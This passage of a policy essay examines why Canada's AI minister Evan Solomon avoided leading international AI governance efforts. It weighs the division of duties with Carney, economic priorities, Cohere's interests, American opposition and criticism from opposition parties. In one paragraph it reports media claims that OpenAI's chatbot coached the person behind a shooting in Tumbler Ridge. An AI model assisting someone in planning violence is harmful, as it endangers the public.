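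Samson also told The Canadian Press that some countries want Canada to do more. He said representatives of governments outside the G7 were looking for a better-connected "catalyst", such as a G7 member, to start a conversation on AI governance, but could not say so publicly. If he is right, a bolder Canada might have gained partners. But these governments would need someone to call meetings and circulate drafts, and Canada could do that without claiming to lead. Solomon's meeting of 18 September was a step in that direction.

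BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reported on a June meeting of experts at the British High Commission in Ottawa, without naming the speakers, as the rules of the event required. Several wanted middle powers to create an authority over AI companies that would be independent of Washington and Beijing, potentially with Canada in the lead. But one policy adviser said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen", because Canada lacks the bargaining power. The adviser proposed building the coalition first and making demands later. That is a respectable reason for a minister to avoid grand claims, and it would fit what Solomon did, but nobody in the government has given it.

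### Does Solomon leave diplomacy to Carney?

Carney signed the Call, raised the board with other leaders and discussed AI governance with Xi Jinping. Solomon is responsible for AI policy at home, so he may have answered the leadership question only in terms of his own portfolio. Prime ministers usually handle talks between heads of government, and a minister who described the state of those talks could embarrass the prime minister.

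The division is not very neat in practice. Solomon discussed the board with his G7 counterparts the day before the Ottawa exchange, as The Canadian Press reported, and he made the urgent case for it himself in December. Carney has also answered questions about domestic law. Late in September, media reports suggested that OpenAI's chatbot had coached the person behind a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies could be held accountable. Carney told reporters on 29 September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, according to CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026). He did not make clear whether he meant a digital safety bill the government had already proposed or something new.

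Responsibility for AI within the cabinet was unclear from the start. When Solomon took office in May 2025, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked who would really lead on AI policy (Geist, 2025). He thought too many ministers were involved, since the industry, heritage, public safety and justice portfolios all had a part in it. A minister in that position might prefer to talk about bills he controls.

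The division of work could explain why Solomon turned to chatbot rules, but not why he left the leadership question open, since he could have said that the Prime Minister was leading the effort. It is probably a minor cause at most.

### Economic priorities and Cohere

The Carney government came to office more interested in using AI than in restricting it. Under Justin Trudeau, François-Philippe Champagne could boast that Canada might be the first country to introduce AI legislation. Solomon said early on that Canada would not go it alone without the United States and China, The Canadian Press reported in December 2025. This is the closest any official has come to giving a reason for holding back. But he was talking about regulation in general, and a global board would let Canada act with other countries.

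Samson told the agency that Carney needs productivity growth and sees AI as one of the few areas that can provide some. Heidi Tworek, a historian at the University of British Columbia, said the government was "much more concerned about the sort of innovation piece" than about regulation. The strategy published six months later supported her view. The government committed at least C$2 billion and hoped AI would create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, the Western Standard reported. A minister responsible for those targets has a reason to avoid being known abroad as the leader of a campaign for tighter control.

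Cohere gives Ottawa a more specific reason for caution. The company is Canada's best-known developer of large language models, and Gomez suspects his American rivals of writing rules to serve themselves, which he calls "regulatory capture". The danger is real because safety testing has large fixed costs. If every developer had to employ a testing team of the same size and commission the same outside evaluations, OpenAI could easily afford it, but a smaller rival might have to cut research to pay for it.

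Gomez may be right about regulatory capture, but he also benefits if Canadians distrust his American competitors. *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he gave this warning in June, and Cohere sells an alternative to those providers. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the company was hearing from more potential customers after the US order, according to BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*.

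At the G7, he wanted an international standard that "guarantees ownership of models, data, and local compute", AP reported. After the lunch in Evian, where he sat beside Carney, he spoke of a consensus on aligning standards between democracies. In Montreal, he rejected letting a few companies write the standards and asked for an approach that involved more parties. A board led by Canada might suit Cohere better than one designed in Washington with OpenAI and Anthropic taking part.

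Economic priorities are a good explanation of why Canada regulates lightly at home, but a weaker one of why it would avoid leading abroad. In July, Solomon himself told Soltys (2026), in *Minister Evan Solomon on Canada's AI strategy, sovereignty, and social media*, that "either we make the rules here, or we follow someone else's". He was speaking about Canada's own laws, but the argument applies at least as well to international rules, because the countries that do the early drafting tend to shape them.

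American opposition, combined with the board's need for American membership, is the best-supported of the four explanations. It fits Carney's reported offer in June, his careful words about the Anthropic order and Canada's greater confidence on projects that do not need Washington. The wish to attract other countries probably contributed too. This is a judgement about motives that a cabinet document or a frank interview could overturn.

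### What did Canadian critics want?

The opposition parties argued mainly about the June strategy and do not appear to have published a response to the Call. Melissa Lantsman, deputy leader of the Conservative Party, called the strategy a "rhetorically ambitious illusion that lacks details on everything" and said it did nothing about growing intrusions into Canadians' privacy. She did not call for Canada to lead international talks or for AI companies to face fewer rules.

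The New Democratic Party (NDP), which is to the left of Carney's Liberals, wanted more regulation. Its leader, Avi Lewis, described the strategy as "heavy on hype, but light on the right guardrails", according to the NDP (2026). In May, he had asked for a regulatory framework before the country rushed ahead with data centres. VOCM's *The federal NDP calls the federal government's new AI strategy* reported that Don Davies, an NDP member of Parliament, called the strategy "reckless and inadequate" and wanted the government to scrap it. A technology stability board would help with few of the NDP's complaints, which were about workers, surveillance and children.

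The public probably agrees with the NDP on the principle. In a Leger poll published in August 2025, 85 per cent of Canadians said governments should regulate AI. But that figure doesn't show whether people care which country leads at the UN, and chatbots are more familiar than capability thresholds. For that reason alone, Solomon's habit of turning to domestic measures may be good politics.

The clearest demand for international leadership came from outside Parliament. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis*, the non-profit AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS Canada) argued that the country's "only option is a global solution" and that it was well placed to lead one. The case for a global solution is persuasive, since Canada cannot control American or Chinese developers by itself. Whether Canada is well placed to lead depends on what leading means, because its respected researchers and good relations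 with many governments are more useful for bringing countries together than for making developers comply.

Few people in the Canadian debate asked openly for less oversight of frontier models. Gomez came closest, but his objection was to who would write the rules. Just Security's *A Rule-of-Law Model for Governing AI Risks* was more favourable to Ottawa, presenting its strategy and Japan's approach as a middle way between European regulation and American reliance on markets.

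Solomon had defended his policy in similar terms in December 2025, saying there was a "sweet spot" between the EU's over-regulation and the approach of the United States and China. He denied having changed course: "Our position is exactly where we have been." In the House of Commons on 2 June, a speaker defending the government replied that it was the first to have a minister of AI overseeing how Canada could adopt the technology safely (openparliament.ca, 2026). Having a minister is some evidence that the government takes the subject seriously, but it does not address the demand that Canada do more abroad.
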